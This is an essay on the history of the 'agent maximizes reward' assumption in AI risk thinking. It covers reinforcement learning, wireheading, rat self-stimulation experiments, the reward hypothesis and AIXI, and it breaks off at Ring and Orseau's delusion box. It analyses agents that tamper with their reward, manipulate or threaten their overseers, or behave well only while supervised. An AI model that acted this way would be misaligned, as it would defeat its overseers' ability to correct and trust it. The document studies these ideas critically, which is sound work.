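# Reward maximization as a default assumption in early AI risk thinking

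## What it means to say that an agent maximizes reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical scores called rewards. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robots and, more recently, language models. Many early writers on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence pictured it as a reinforcement learner. They commonly assumed that a capable enough agent would try to get as much reward as it could by any available means, including deceiving its designers or seizing the machinery that issues the rewards.

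Researchers have since disputed that assumption, but the dispute is hard to follow because "the agent maximizes reward" is used in two ways. Reinforcement learning textbooks routinely use the sentence in a modest technical sense, while writers on risk have used it to predict what a powerful machine will try to do.

### The reinforcement-learning loop

A cleaning robot works in an office while a supervisor watches and presses a button each time the robot puts a piece of trash in the bin. Each press sends a 1 to the robot's learning software, which records a 0 at all other times. The recorded number is the *reward*. The *agent* is the part of the robot that makes decisions, and the *environment* is everything the agent acts on, including the supervisor and the button as well as the floor, the trash and the bin. At each time step, the agent receives an *observation*, such as a camera image,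 and chooses an *action*, such as rolling forward or closing the gripper. The environment changes in response, the agent receives a reward and a new observation, and the loop repeats.

A single reward is a poor guide to how well the robot is doing, since a long drive to a far corner earns nothing until the trash lands in the bin. Engineers therefore judge behaviour by the *return*, the sum of rewards over time. They usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return from step *t* onward is

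$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

With γ at 0.9, an immediate reward of 1 counts in full and the same reward ten steps later counts for about 0.35. A robot that earned 1 at every step forever would have a return of 10.

The *policy* is the rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. In modern systems it is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The *value function* of a policy gives the expected return from a given situation if the agent follows that policy from then on. An *optimal policy* is one whose expected return is at least as high as that of any other policy. Every task with finitely many situations, actions and rewards (and a discount factor below 1) has at least one optimal policy, though for some tasks, such as chess, nobody can find one.

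Writers have often used the terms *utility function* and *loss function* interchangeably with reward. A utility function ranks outcomes or whole histories by how good they are for an agent. A loss function is the quantity whose gradient a training procedure uses to adjust a network's weights.

### Where the reward number goes

People speak of rewarding the robot as they would speak of rewarding a dog, and the phrase blurs two pieces of software. The policy selects actions. The training algorithm changes the policy. A simple case is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. The policy acts for a while, and the algorithm records each situation *s*, the action *a* that the policy took there, and the return *G* that followed. It then shifts the weights θ:

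$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi(a \mid s, \theta)$$

Here π(*a* | *s*, θ) is the probability that the policy picks that action in that situation. The gradient ∇ points in the direction that raises this probability fastest, and α sets the size of the step. A large return makes the action noticeably more likely in similar situations, and a return of zero changes nothing. Most versions first subtract a baseline, such as the average return, so that a worse-than-usual outcome makes an action less likely.

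In this formula, the reward multiplies the update. The inputs of π are the situation and the weights, so the reward ordinarily goes to the training algorithm and not to the policy. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) describes the same arrangement for language models, in which engineers start from a pretrained model, assign a reward to its complete response to a prompt, and use that reward to adjust the weights. Once training is over and the weights are fixed, the robot will go on cleaning even if the supervisor unplugs the button.

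There are exceptions. Designers can include past rewards in the observation, and a network with a memory may then learn to change its behaviour when the rewards stop, without further changes to its weights. Other agents plan by estimating, before each action, how much reward every available course of action would bring, and then choosing the one with the highest estimate. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's uncomputable ideal agent, is the pure case of this kind of planning.

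### A button within reach

Suppose now that the button is on a wall where the robot can press it. Pressing it sends a 1 to the learning software even when there is no trash in the bin. If the robot did this, it would be *wireheading*, which means obtaining reward by acting on the reward mechanism instead of doing what the designers meant the reward to encourage. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as shortcutting the reward sensor. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the word for interfering with either the implemented reward function (the program that turns information about the world into a number) or its output.

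Wireheading differs from exploiting a badly chosen reward. A robot that empties the bin and refills it also earns reward for nothing useful, but the button still registers trash going in, as the supervisor intended. The mistake was choosing to count that. A robot that presses the button itself corrupts the count. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) makes the same distinction, treating wireheading as a special case of reward hacking, and notes that the remedies differ. Refilling the bin calls for a better-specified reward, while pressing the button calls for a design in which the agent cannot get control of its reward signal.

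Whether the robot will press the button depends on which of four claims "the agent maximizes reward" expresses.

### Four claims in one sentence

"An agent maximizes reward" can be read as a statement of the task, in which case it describes how engineers score policies. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, defines the objective J(θ) in the usual way, as the expected discounted sum of rewards over the trajectories that a policy with weights θ produces. This objective doesn't predict what a particular policy will do. For the robot at the button, it implies only that pressing the button without any trash would raise the score, if the sum counts the signal rather than the trash.

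The claim that an agent maximizes reward is true by definition if it describes the optimal policy, since an optimal policy is whichever one earns the most reward. Working out what that policy does also requires specifying the environment, including which actions are possible, where the reward button is, and whose presses count. Formal treatments commonly assume that the agent cannot control how reward is computed. In such a model, a robot rewarded for cleaning has no button to press, so its optimal policy is to clean.

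Once the button is included in the model, we can calculate whether the optimal policy presses it. Suppose γ is 0.9, the robot needs ten steps for each piece of trash, the trash never runs out, and nobody interferes. Cleaning forever has a return of about 0.59. If the button is twenty steps away, driving there and pressing it at every step from then on has a return of about 1.22, so the optimal policy wireheads. If the button is twenty-seven steps away or more, discounting makes pressing it worth less than cleaning, so the optimal policy leaves it alone. With a discount factor closer to 1, the optimal policy would have the robot cross a much larger building to reach the button. An optimal policy can therefore favor pressing the button, but this depends on these details and doesn't follow from the word "maximize".

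As a claim about the result of training, "the agent maximizes reward" means that training produces a policy with the highest return, or close to it. This assumes that the search converges on the optimal policy, or on one that behaves the same way near the button. Standard proofs of convergence assume that the learner tries every action in every situation again and again, which no robot in an office does. If the robot never touched the button during training, no update rewarded pressing it, and we would expect the robot to drive past. If it bumped into the button in the first week and received a 1, the update made another press more likely, and pressing it may have become a habit. The prediction therefore depends on the history of training, which is not part of the definition of the optimal policy.

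Practitioners take for granted that a trained policy may earn less than the maximum reward. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* evaluates a learned policy by its suboptimality, which is how far its expected reward falls below the best available. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes a language model that earns reward both for correct answers and for putting its answers in the right format. The problems are too hard for it, so its format score climbs to the maximum while its accuracy stays near zero. A policy that also answered correctly would have earned more, so training increased the reward without maximizing it. Yet the guide calls the reachable reward "the one the model will chase", which shows how easily people still confuse a result of training with a motive.

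*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) gives a sharper example. It trained agents with PPO, a widely used relative of REINFORCE, and gave them a reward for relieving simulated needs, with a provable cap on the return it could yield. The agents could also fill this signal themselves. In both tasks tried, they learned to do so and ended their episodes with their needs relieved and the task unsolved, although solving it was optimal at every setting checked. Agents did worse with a self-fillable signal than with no signal at all, and a modest penalty for resetting the signal restored the task behaviour. Two tasks are a narrow base, but these agents wireheaded because training had failed to find the policy with the highest return, not because they maximized reward too well, which is the common expectation.

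The remaining claim is about motive, namely that the trained robot chooses actions because it expects them to bring reward. This follows from a successful training run only if the robot succeeded because it aimed at reward and would keep that aim outside training. The training record cannot establish this. In the office, the button was pressed only after a piece of trash went into the bin, so a robot that aimed to get trash into the bin would have earned the same return as one that aimed at button presses. A robot with no real aim, only habits triggered by the sight of trash, would also have earned that return.

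A robot that aims at button presses and a robot that aims at trash in the bin behave differently when the button is within reach. The first will go to the button if it knows what the button does. It may also keep the supervisor away from the plug, or clean diligently under supervision until it has a clear path to the button. The second has no reason to press the button, and might have a reason to avoid pressing it if it could foresee that further updates would train it out of cleaning. Alex Turner, a critic of the assumption, later used the term *reward optimizer* for a system that reliably chooses reward with the task undone over the task done with no reward.

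Most of the alarming predictions depend on the claim that the agent aims at reward. If a robot has only learned a habit of pressing a button, the habit covers just the button it encountered in training, which the supervisor can move. A robot that aims at reward would also have reason to act on buttons, wires and supervisors that played no part in its training.

An agent that plans by estimating reward, such as AIXI, pursues reward because its designers wrote that goal into its rule for choosing actions. Whether a network trained by an algorithm like REINFORCE comes to pursue reward is an empirical question.

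### How the meaning shifts

Some passages in the wireheading literature shift within a few lines between claims about which behaviour maximizes reward and claims about what agents will be motivated to do. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of AIXI and related agents, includes a small grid world with a tile that lets an agent alter its own sensors so that every later reward reads as the largest number JavaScript can safely handle, roughly 10<sup>16</sup>. No other reward on the grid comes close, so stepping on the tile maximizes return, and *AIXIjs* calls wireheading "almost by definition" the most rational thing to do "if one wishes to maximize rewards". This is right about optimal behaviour in that grid. But the same passage begins with the claim that any sufficiently intelligent reinforcement learner "will be motivated to subvert its designer's intentions". A definition cannot establish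 that, because it covers only agents that wish to maximize rewards, and the passage has not shown that every such learner does.

The word "incentive" can blur the same distinction. Everitt and Hutter write that reinforcement-learning agents are "incentivised" to shortcut the sensor. Strictly, an incentive is a fact about payoffs that exists whether or not a given agent responds to it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* more cautiously argues that, since people can see how such exploits would increase reward, there is no principled reason why a future advanced system "designed to maximize reward" could not see it too. That is a good argument about ability, but whether a trained system would use the ability depends on what its training produced, and "designed to maximize reward" describes only the designers' aim.

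The historical claim to test is that early writing on AI risk often inferred a trained system's motive from a statement of the task, or from a property of the optimal policy, without arguing for the premises that inference requires.

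## From pleasure and reinforcement to the reward hypothesis

People explained behaviour by reward long before computers existed, in two traditions that disagree about motive. Hedonists held that creatures act to get pleasure, while behaviourists held that an action becomes more or less likely depending on what followed it in the past, whether or not the creature wants or foresees anything. Reinforcement learning takes its mechanism from behaviourism, but people in the field often describe it in hedonist terms.

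### Motive and mechanism

Jeremy Bentham opened *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) with the claim that "Nature has placed mankind under the governance of two sovereign masters, pain and pleasure". In his account, a person chooses between actions by estimating the pleasure and pain each would bring, giving more weight to those that are intense, long-lasting, certain or near at hand. Weighting by certainty and nearness comes close to the expected discounted return of modern reinforcement learning. But Bentham also held that people seek pleasure, and the definition of a return does not include what an agent seeks.

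Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that opened when the cat pulled a loop or pressed a lever, and he timed their escapes over many trials. The times fell gradually, whereas a sudden drop might have suggested that a cat had worked out the latch. In *Animal Intelligence* (1911) he concluded that responses closely followed by satisfaction become "more firmly connected with the situation", and so more likely when the situation recurs. He called this the law of effect. He defined a satisfying state by the animal's behavior, as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to preserve, though the word "satisfaction" recalls Bentham. Under the law, a cat pulls the loop because doing so worked before, and it need not predict that it will work again.

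B. F. Skinner dropped even the word "satisfaction". He gave rats food for pressing a lever, and called the food a reinforcer if it made them press more often. *“Reinforcement” in behavior theory* (Schoenfeld, 1995) traces the term to Ivan Pavlov's work on conditioned reflexes, where it described a relation between two stimuli. Reinforcement became the central concept of operant conditioning, Skinner's name for learning from consequences. *The Nature of Reinforcement & Its Effects On Acquisition*, a set of course notes, sums up his position as "Reinforcement is whatever has an effect", and adds that most people find this unsatisfactory. The definition doesn't explain why food has the effect, but it spares the experimenter from guessing what a rat wants. REINFORCE, the training algorithm whose formula appeared earlier, is close to the law of effect written as an update rule.

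### Rats at the lever

In the early 1950s at McGill University, James Olds stimulated a rat's brain through an implanted electrode while the rat wandered in an open field. He noticed that it kept going back to where it had received the last shock, according to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *James Olds* (1999). *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* recounts that nobody definitively verified the electrode's location, but X-rays suggested it was in or near the septal area, a region in the middle of the brain.

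Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, then let rats deliver the current to themselves. SimpleStudy's revision notes, *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, describe the design. The experimenters implanted electrodes at various sites in the brains of 15 male rats, let them recover for three days, and put each one in a box with a lever that closed the circuit. Each day's test consisted of three hours with the current on and half an hour with it off. A rat counted as responding in any 30-second interval in which it pressed the lever at least once.

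The four rats with septal electrodes pressed in 75–92% of the intervals while the current was on and in 6–21% once it was off. A rat with an electrode in the hippocampus pressed about as often either way (11% and 14%). Two others, with electrodes in a part of the midbrain, never pressed while the current was on and pressed in 21–31% of intervals when it was off, as if they were avoiding the stimulation. Several sites had only one rat, so the comparison between sites was rough, but the septal effect was large. Olds and Milner called its control over the animal "extreme" (quoted in NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*).

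Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, later reported hourly rates. Without current, rats stepped on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, because it lay in front of the box's only opening, and at most five times an hour after that. With the electrode in the posterior hypothalamus, rates near 5,000 an hour were common, and in part of the midbrain they reached 7,000. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. Not every site produced such sustained pressing. A rat with a septal electrode pressed 1,000 times a day whether it had the pedal for one hour or all 24.

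Olds put the pedal at the end of a maze to test whether the rats wanted the current or had fallen into a compulsive habit of pressing. On the first run of each day, before they had felt any current that day, their average time fell from over 100 seconds to about 50, then 30, then 12 over four days. Well-fed rats also crossed an electrified grid to reach a pedal, and they endured more painful shocks than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would endure to eat. The rats seem to have been pursuing the current rather than pressing a lever by reflex, although a behaviourist could reply that reinforcement had strengthened every turn in the maze. Skinner described only the frequency of the rats' behaviour. In a passage reproduced in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 10* (2022), he wrote that "behavior is sustained in strength for long periods of time".

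For many psychologists, however, the experiment revived hedonism. Norgren (2015) wrote in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* that the 1954 paper "brought pleasure into the brain". The prevailing theory had treated reward as the easing of a drive such as hunger, but Olds pointed out that in this experiment a strong new input to the brain was rewarding in itself.

The word "wirehead" comes from Larry Niven's 1969 novella *Death by Ecstasy*, where it means someone addicted to electrical stimulation of the brain's pleasure centre. In the story, investigators find a wirehead who has apparently starved to death while the current was on. AI researchers borrowed the term and later applied it to earlier experiments on rats. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, calls Olds and Milner's report "the original wireheading paper" and treats an artificial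 agent that inflates its own observed reward as a precise analogue of the rat. The analogy is weaker than that, because the rats first stepped on the pedal by accident and pressed it more after feeling the current. In this they resemble the office robot that bumps into its button in the first week. Their behaviour is not evidence that a clever animal would seek out stimulation it had never felt.

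### Learning machines

Alan Turing's report *Intelligent Machinery* (1948) described a machine with one input for pleasure and another for pain. It starts with an incomplete table of what to do in each configuration. When it reaches a gap, it fills in an action at random and marks the entry as tentative. A pain stimulus cancels all the tentative entries, and a pleasure stimulus makes them permanent. Despite the hedonistic names of its inputs, the machine follows Thorndike's procedure and doesn't predict pleasure or compare ways of getting it.

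Other early devices worked in the same way. In 1951 Marvin Minsky and Dean Edmonds built the SNARC, a machine with about forty artificial synapses that simulated a rat in a maze. When the simulated rat did well, the operator pressed a button, and a motor raised the probability that the recently active synapses would pass on a signal. Donald Michie's MENACE, from the early 1960s, learned to play noughts and crosses. It consisted of some 300 matchboxes, one for each position, containing coloured beads that stood for moves. Michie chose each move by drawing a bead at random. After a win he added beads of the colours he had drawn, and after a loss he removed the drawn beads. MENACE became hard to beat, although it had no desire to win.

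Harry Klopf, a researcher for the US Air Force, thought that learning researchers had come to concentrate on correcting errors and had lost sight of the drive to get something from the environment. In a 1972 report and in his book *The Hedonistic Neuron* (1982), he proposed that every neuron is a hedonist, for which excitation is pleasure and inhibition is pain, and that it adjusts its connections to get more excitation and less inhibition. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton began working together at the University of Massachusetts in the late 1970s on a project to assess Klopf's ideas.

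The mathematics of maximization came instead from optimal control. In the 1950s Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming for problems in which an engineer writes down a cost or a payoff and computes the sequence of controls that gives the best total. The method does not involve motives. During the 1980s researchers combined these methods with trial-and-error learning, which gave reinforcement learning its modern form.

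Sutton and Barto's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (1998), brings these ideas together in its opening, which defines reinforcement learning as "learning what to do", or how to "map situations to actions", "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". Skinner treated reinforcement as something that happened to behaviour, but here it has become a number to make as large as possible. The phrase "so as to" could refer to the purpose of the engineer, the learning algorithm or the agent. The textbook leans towards the agent. It calls maximizing total reward the agent's "sole objective", and the second edition (2018) compares rewards in a biological system to "the experiences of pleasure or pain". This is unobjectionable as a definition of a problem, but a reader who takes it as psychology will picture an agent that pursues a number the way Bentham's person pursues pleasure.

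### A learning signal that is not pleasure

Meanwhile neuroscientists were finding reasons to separate learning signals from pleasure. During the decades after 1954 they came to agree that neurons releasing dopamine play a crucial part in self-stimulation, as *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* describes, and dopamine acquired a popular reputation as the brain's pleasure chemical. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague published *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, which compared recordings from the dopamine neurons of monkeys with temporal-difference learning, a method that Sutton had developed. At each step this method computes a prediction error:

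$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)$$

*V* is the learner's current estimate of the return from a situation *S*. The error is positive when things turn out better than the estimate and negative when they turn out worse, and the learner uses it to correct the estimate.

Suppose that a light always precedes a drop of juice worth 1, that the light comes without warning, and that γ is 1. Before the monkey has learned the connection, the juice is a surprise and the error on its arrival is 1. After training, the light raises the estimate from 0 to 1, so the error of 1 occurs at the light. When the juice arrives, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the experimenter withholds the juice, the error at that moment is −1. The neurons followed this pattern: they fired in a burst at unexpected juice, shifted the burst to the light after training, and fell below their usual rate when expected juice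 did not come.

If the bursts were pleasure, a monkey would get none from juice it expected, which is hard to believe. Kent Berridge, Terry Robinson and colleagues found more direct evidence in rats that had lost almost all their dopamine. The rats no longer sought food, but when sugar reached their tongues they still made the facial movements that normally go with liking it. Berridge and Robinson took this to mean that dopamine matters for wanting, so researchers still disagree about whether it has a role beyond learning. Either way, the current in Olds's experiments may only have imitated the signal that strengthens whatever a rat has just done, so the experiments do not show that an animal working for current is working for pleasure.

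### What the reward hypothesis claims

Sutton named the field's working assumption the reward hypothesis. In a formulation that later papers date to 2004, he proposed that every goal or purpose "can be well thought of as maximization" of the total reward an agent can expect to receive, where each reward is a single number.

The sentence is about how goals can be described, even though it contains the word "maximization". *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares the hypothesis's original purpose to that of the expected utility hypothesis in economics, which was to organize thinking about goals. If the reward hypothesis is true, the office supervisor can express the goal of a clean office as a reward to be maximized, but that doesn't settle what a robot trained on that reward will want.

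The reward hypothesis can be true while implying little about an agent's motives. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that if a goal is just a particular fixed policy, the hypothesis is trivially true, because we can define a reward of +1 whenever the agent does what the policy prescribes and −1 otherwise. A robot that drives in circles all day can then be correctly described as a perfect maximizer of reward for driving in circles, even if it has never received a reward of any kind.

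The hypothesis nevertheless raised the standing of reinforcement learning as a general model of intelligence. A later and stronger claim, "reward is enough", holds that the abilities we associate with intelligence serve the maximization of reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) combine the hypothesis with John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. They observe that if both are right, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI. They add in a footnote that a system able to achieve every goal might have to maximize cumulative reward "at least implicitly", but the circling robot also maximizes reward implicitly.

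### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Researchers working on the hypothesis have studied formally which goals a reward can capture. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagined a designer, Alice, who must convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, through a reward function. They restricted her to Markov rewards, which can depend only on the current situation, the action and the situation that follows. Alice may define the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of Bob's possible trajectories. Abel and colleagues proved that each of these three kinds includes tasks that no Markov reward can capture.

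In one of the paper's examples, Bob moves on a grid and may choose any direction, as long as he always moves the same way. A smaller case shows why reward can fail to capture such a task. Bob goes back and forth between two rooms, with the same two actions available in each, and Alice accepts any policy that uses a different action in each room. If both of the policies that do this earn the highest possible return, then both actions must be optimal in both rooms. But then a policy that uses the same action in both rooms also earns the highest return, so Alice can't use reward to rule it out. She can solve this by including Bob's last action in the description of the current situation, so that the reward can depend on it.

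Such cases also arise outside contrived examples. When Abel and colleagues drew sets of acceptable policies at random in small environments, typically with four situations and three actions, nearly every setting they tried included tasks that no Markov reward could express. They also gave an efficient algorithm that Alice could use to find a suitable reward whenever one exists. She needs to know which environment Bob will work in, because a task that has a suitable reward in each of two environments may have no single reward that suits both.

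Abel and colleagues assume that Bob is "the standard reward-maximizing RL agent" and set aside how reward affects learning. Their theorems are about whether the policies with the highest return are the ones Alice wanted.

### Five conditions on a goal

Bowling and colleagues asked what a goal must be like for the reward hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a preference between histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions, or between gambles over histories. A Markov reward, together with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, can represent such a preference if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms.

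Four of the axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. *Completeness* requires that for every pair of histories, either one is better or they are equally good. A supervisor who can't compare a clean office with an undisturbed meeting fails it. *Transitivity* rules out cycles. If emptying bins is better than sweeping and sweeping is better than idling, emptying bins must be better than idling. Under *independence*, mixing the same third possibility into two options must not change which is better. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same flip between a banana and chocolate. *Continuity* requires that if an apple is better than a banana and a banana is better than chocolate, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as a certain banana. A supervisor who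 would reject any chance of an injured visitor, however small the chance and however clean the office, violates continuity.

The axiom that Bowling and colleagues added, *temporal γ-indifference*, concerns time. Suppose that one history is better than another by some amount, and that the same step *t* now comes before both. The gap between them may stay the same or shrink, but only by a factor γ(*t*) that depends on the step and not on what follows it. The two-room task breaks this rule, because Bob's action in one room reverses which action is better in the next. When all five axioms hold, the value *u* of a history *h* with the step *t* placed in front is

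$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\, u(h)$$

which is a reward for the step plus the discounted value of the rest.

Some ordinary goals fail these conditions. A taxi company might want its cars to be as fast as possible while keeping average energy use under a limit. On its own, a fast trip that exceeds the limit is unacceptable, and a slower one is better. Mixed with enough low-energy trips, the fast trip keeps the average under the limit and becomes the better choice, which violates independence. Wanting a high return with little variation can violate the time axiom, because the best next action may depend on how lucky the agent has been so far. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) finds that Markov rewards cannot express some tasks with several objectives, some that involve attitudes to risk, and some with conditions on what the agent could do as well as what it does. *Three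 Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* argues that designers who write a goal as a reward have already ruled out values that cannot easily be compared.

Whether the reward hypothesis is true therefore depends on what counts as a goal, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, also concludes. It also matters whose goal it is. Bowling and colleagues prove one version of their result for the agent's own preferences and another for those of a designer who sends the agent a reward signal. They answer the objection that people are irrational by distinguishing the expression of a goal from the behaviour that emerges in pursuing it.

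## AIXI and the delusion box, 2000 to 2011

Marcus Hutter proposed a mathematical definition of an agent that pursues reward, leaving aside how anyone might build it. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2000) describes a system meant to act as well as possible in any environment that a computer program can simulate, with no advance information about which environment it is in. He later called the system AIXI. Hutter started from the premise that most or all facets of intelligence can be formulated as maximizing some utility function. AIXI maximizes the sum of its future rewards, which the 2000 report calls "credit".

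### Reading the formula

Much of the construction was standard. If an agent knows how likely its environment is to respond in each possible way to each action, decision theory already tells it to choose the actions with the highest expected total reward. Hutter wanted an agent that could start without this knowledge. He borrowed a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff had published in 1964, which considers every program that could have produced the data so far and trusts short programs more than long ones. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the simplest version of the combined agent in one line. With *e* for an observation *o* and a reward *r* received together, and 1:*m* for steps 1 to *m*, it amounts to

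$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \Big[\sum_{i=k}^{m} r_i\Big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula picks the agent's action *a* at step *k* of a lifetime of *m* steps. It is easiest to read from the right. Here *q* is a program that might be running the environment, and *U* is a universal computer that executes it. Given the agent's actions, the program outputs a sequence of observations *o* and rewards *r*. The rightmost sum includes only programs whose output matches everything the agent has received so far and the particular future under consideration. AIXI learns only by eliminating programs as soon as their output disagrees with the history.

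Each remaining program has the weight 2<sup>−ℓ(*q*)</sup>, where ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a program ten bits longer than another counts about a thousandth as much. This is a numerical form of Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more trust.

The terms in square brackets add up to the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life, with no discount factor. To their left, each Σ averages over the observations and rewards that might come next, and each max selects the best action. The two alternate because the agent will see the result of one action before it chooses another. A chess program searches ahead in much the same way, but it assumes the opponent will make the best reply. AIXI instead averages over all the possible responses from its environment.

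Suppose that AIXI controls the office robot, that the robot has ten steps left, and that only two programs still fit its history. In a program 10 bits long, the button on the wall works and every press brings a reward of 1. In a program 12 bits long, the button is dead. Cleaning earns 0.6 per step in both. (Programs for a real office would be far longer, but only the difference in length matters here.) The weights make a working button four times as likely as a dead one, so its probability is 80%. Cleaning throughout earns 6, and pressing throughout has an expected return of 0.8 × 10 = 8. Pressing once and then deciding is better still:

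$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times (9 \times 0.6) = 9.08$$

AIXI therefore presses the button. With these rewards, one press would be worth trying even if the button had only a 14% chance of working. Unlike the robot trained by REINFORCE, which has to bump into the button first, AIXI may go to a button it has never touched, because it can infer from other experience that pressing it will bring reward.

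### A goal that experience cannot change

AIXI's experience changes its predictions but not its goal. REINFORCE uses each reward to adjust the policy, whereas AIXI receives the reward as part of its input and treats it as evidence about which program is running the environment.

In a 2012 article, Hutter asks whether a robot with an AIXI brain would commit suicide. He answers "likely yes" if its upbringing has led it to expect heaven, meaning maximal reward forever, and likely no if it expects hell. The robot wants the same thing in both cases, but behaves in opposite ways because its upbringing has given it opposite beliefs.

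Maximizing reward is both AIXI's task and its motive. Its policy is optimal relative to its own beliefs about the environment, and it was not trained, so training could not have given it some other aim. All of this is true by definition, because Hutter wrote the sum of rewards into the rule by which AIXI chooses its actions. AIXI is therefore no evidence that intelligent systems in general tend to seek reward.

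In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a gentler introduction to the theory, Hutter (2003) writes that the agent's goal "should be to maximize received rewards". He explains that people will eventually be the agent's environment and will want to dictate what is good and what is wrong. He also writes that AI systems should be useful to humans. People were supposed to reward useful behaviour, so that the agent would behave usefully to earn the reward.

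AIXI's formula has no term for who issues the reward or what they meant by it. A program in which reward follows useful work has the same weight as an equally short program in which reward follows from leaning a brick against the reward button. If both fit the history, AIXI chooses the course of action with the larger expected total reward.

Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can work out which of all possible programs fit a given history. Hutter designed a bounded version, AIXI*tl*, which competes with all programs up to length *l* that run for at most time *t* per step. Each step takes time of the order of *t* · 2<sup>*l*</sup>, and for programs of 100 bits, 2<sup>*l*</sup> is already about 10<sup>30</sup>. Hutter therefore offered AIXI as a standard for practical systems to approach. By 2011 one rough approximation, MC-AIXI-CTW, had learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simplified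 form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

### A warning from a mailing list

In April 2002 Hutter introduced his theory to an internet mailing list and invited discussion. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, replied the next day in *Re: decision theory papers* (Dai, 2002). He observed that Hutter had placed the agent's real goals in the part of the environment that evaluates the agent's decisions and gives out rewards. Unless that evaluator is as intelligent as the agent, Dai argued, the agent will exploit its weaknesses and collect rewards while achieving nothing. He gave drug abusers as an example. Assuming a clever enough evaluator would only move the problem elsewhere.

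Dai proposed putting the evaluation inside the agent and letting its objectives concern the state of the environment rather than the information the agent receives. Otherwise, he pointed out, the theory could not explain why people care about things they will never see, such as what happens after they die. He expected this change to be very difficult because there was little theory about the internal states of arbitrary programs. Dai later recalled that Hutter had not replied. Daniel Dewey and Bill Hibbard developed proposals of this kind from 2011.

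Hutter discussed the danger in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. The closing discussion of his 2000 report covers many of the same topics but does not mention the danger. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* is dated January 2003 but cites works from 2004, so the passage about the danger may have been written after that date. Nothing in the passage shows whether Dai's message prompted it.

Hutter warns that a sufficiently intelligent agent might threaten or psychologically manipulate its teachers to get more reward. He calls this a general sociological problem that has "nothing specifically to do with AIXI", since any intelligence superior to humans is capable of manipulating them. He is right about the capability, but AIXI's formula also gives the agent a reason to use it. AIXI always has something to gain from influencing whoever controls its reward, while a highly intelligent machine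 that cared about getting trash into the bin would manipulate its supervisor only if that helped get the trash there.

Hutter then considers a case with no humans to manipulate, such as one in which the reward serves the agent's survival. In that case, AIXI "may directly hack into its reward feedback". Hutter thinks it will probably resist, because hacking is unlikely to help it survive in the long term. He compares AIXI to the many people who avoid hard drugs because of the eventual consequences.

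Hutter returned to the question in 2012, in a list of what might happen if a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain were at large in society. He writes that it would "likely" not take drugs, meaning hack its reward system, because the long-term reward would be small, and he adds "(death)". He does not say whether it would manipulate or threaten its teacher. He also leaves open whether pure reward maximizers would be egoists, psychopaths, killers or friendly, and he considers it imperative to investigate some of these questions rigorously before anyone risks the experiment.

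The comparison with drugs works only if the drug is deadly. AIXI values survival only as a means to further reward. Suppose a robot can expect to earn 500 from honest work, at 0.5 per step over 1,000 steps. If hacking raises the reward to 1 per step but wrecks the robot after 100 steps, it earns only 100, so AIXI will not hack. If the hacked robot would last more than 500 steps, AIXI will hack. Human addicts may stop eating and looking after themselves, but a robot whose reward input is stuck at 1 can still recharge its battery, and has reason to, because running longer earns it more reward.

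Others were more certain than Hutter about what AIXI would do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who used AIXI as a cautionary example, later wrote that Hutter had come to accept that AIXI would kill its users and seize its reward button. Hutter denied ever saying so and said these were mainly open questions.

### The delusion box

In his 2012 list, after his "likely no" on drugs, Hutter cited a paper that had reached the opposite conclusion. In that paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) object that theories such as Hutter's place the agent outside its environment. His model treats the agent and the environment as two machines that exchange messages but cannot reach each other's internal workings. A real robot is part of the office and can reach its own camera, cables and reward receiver.

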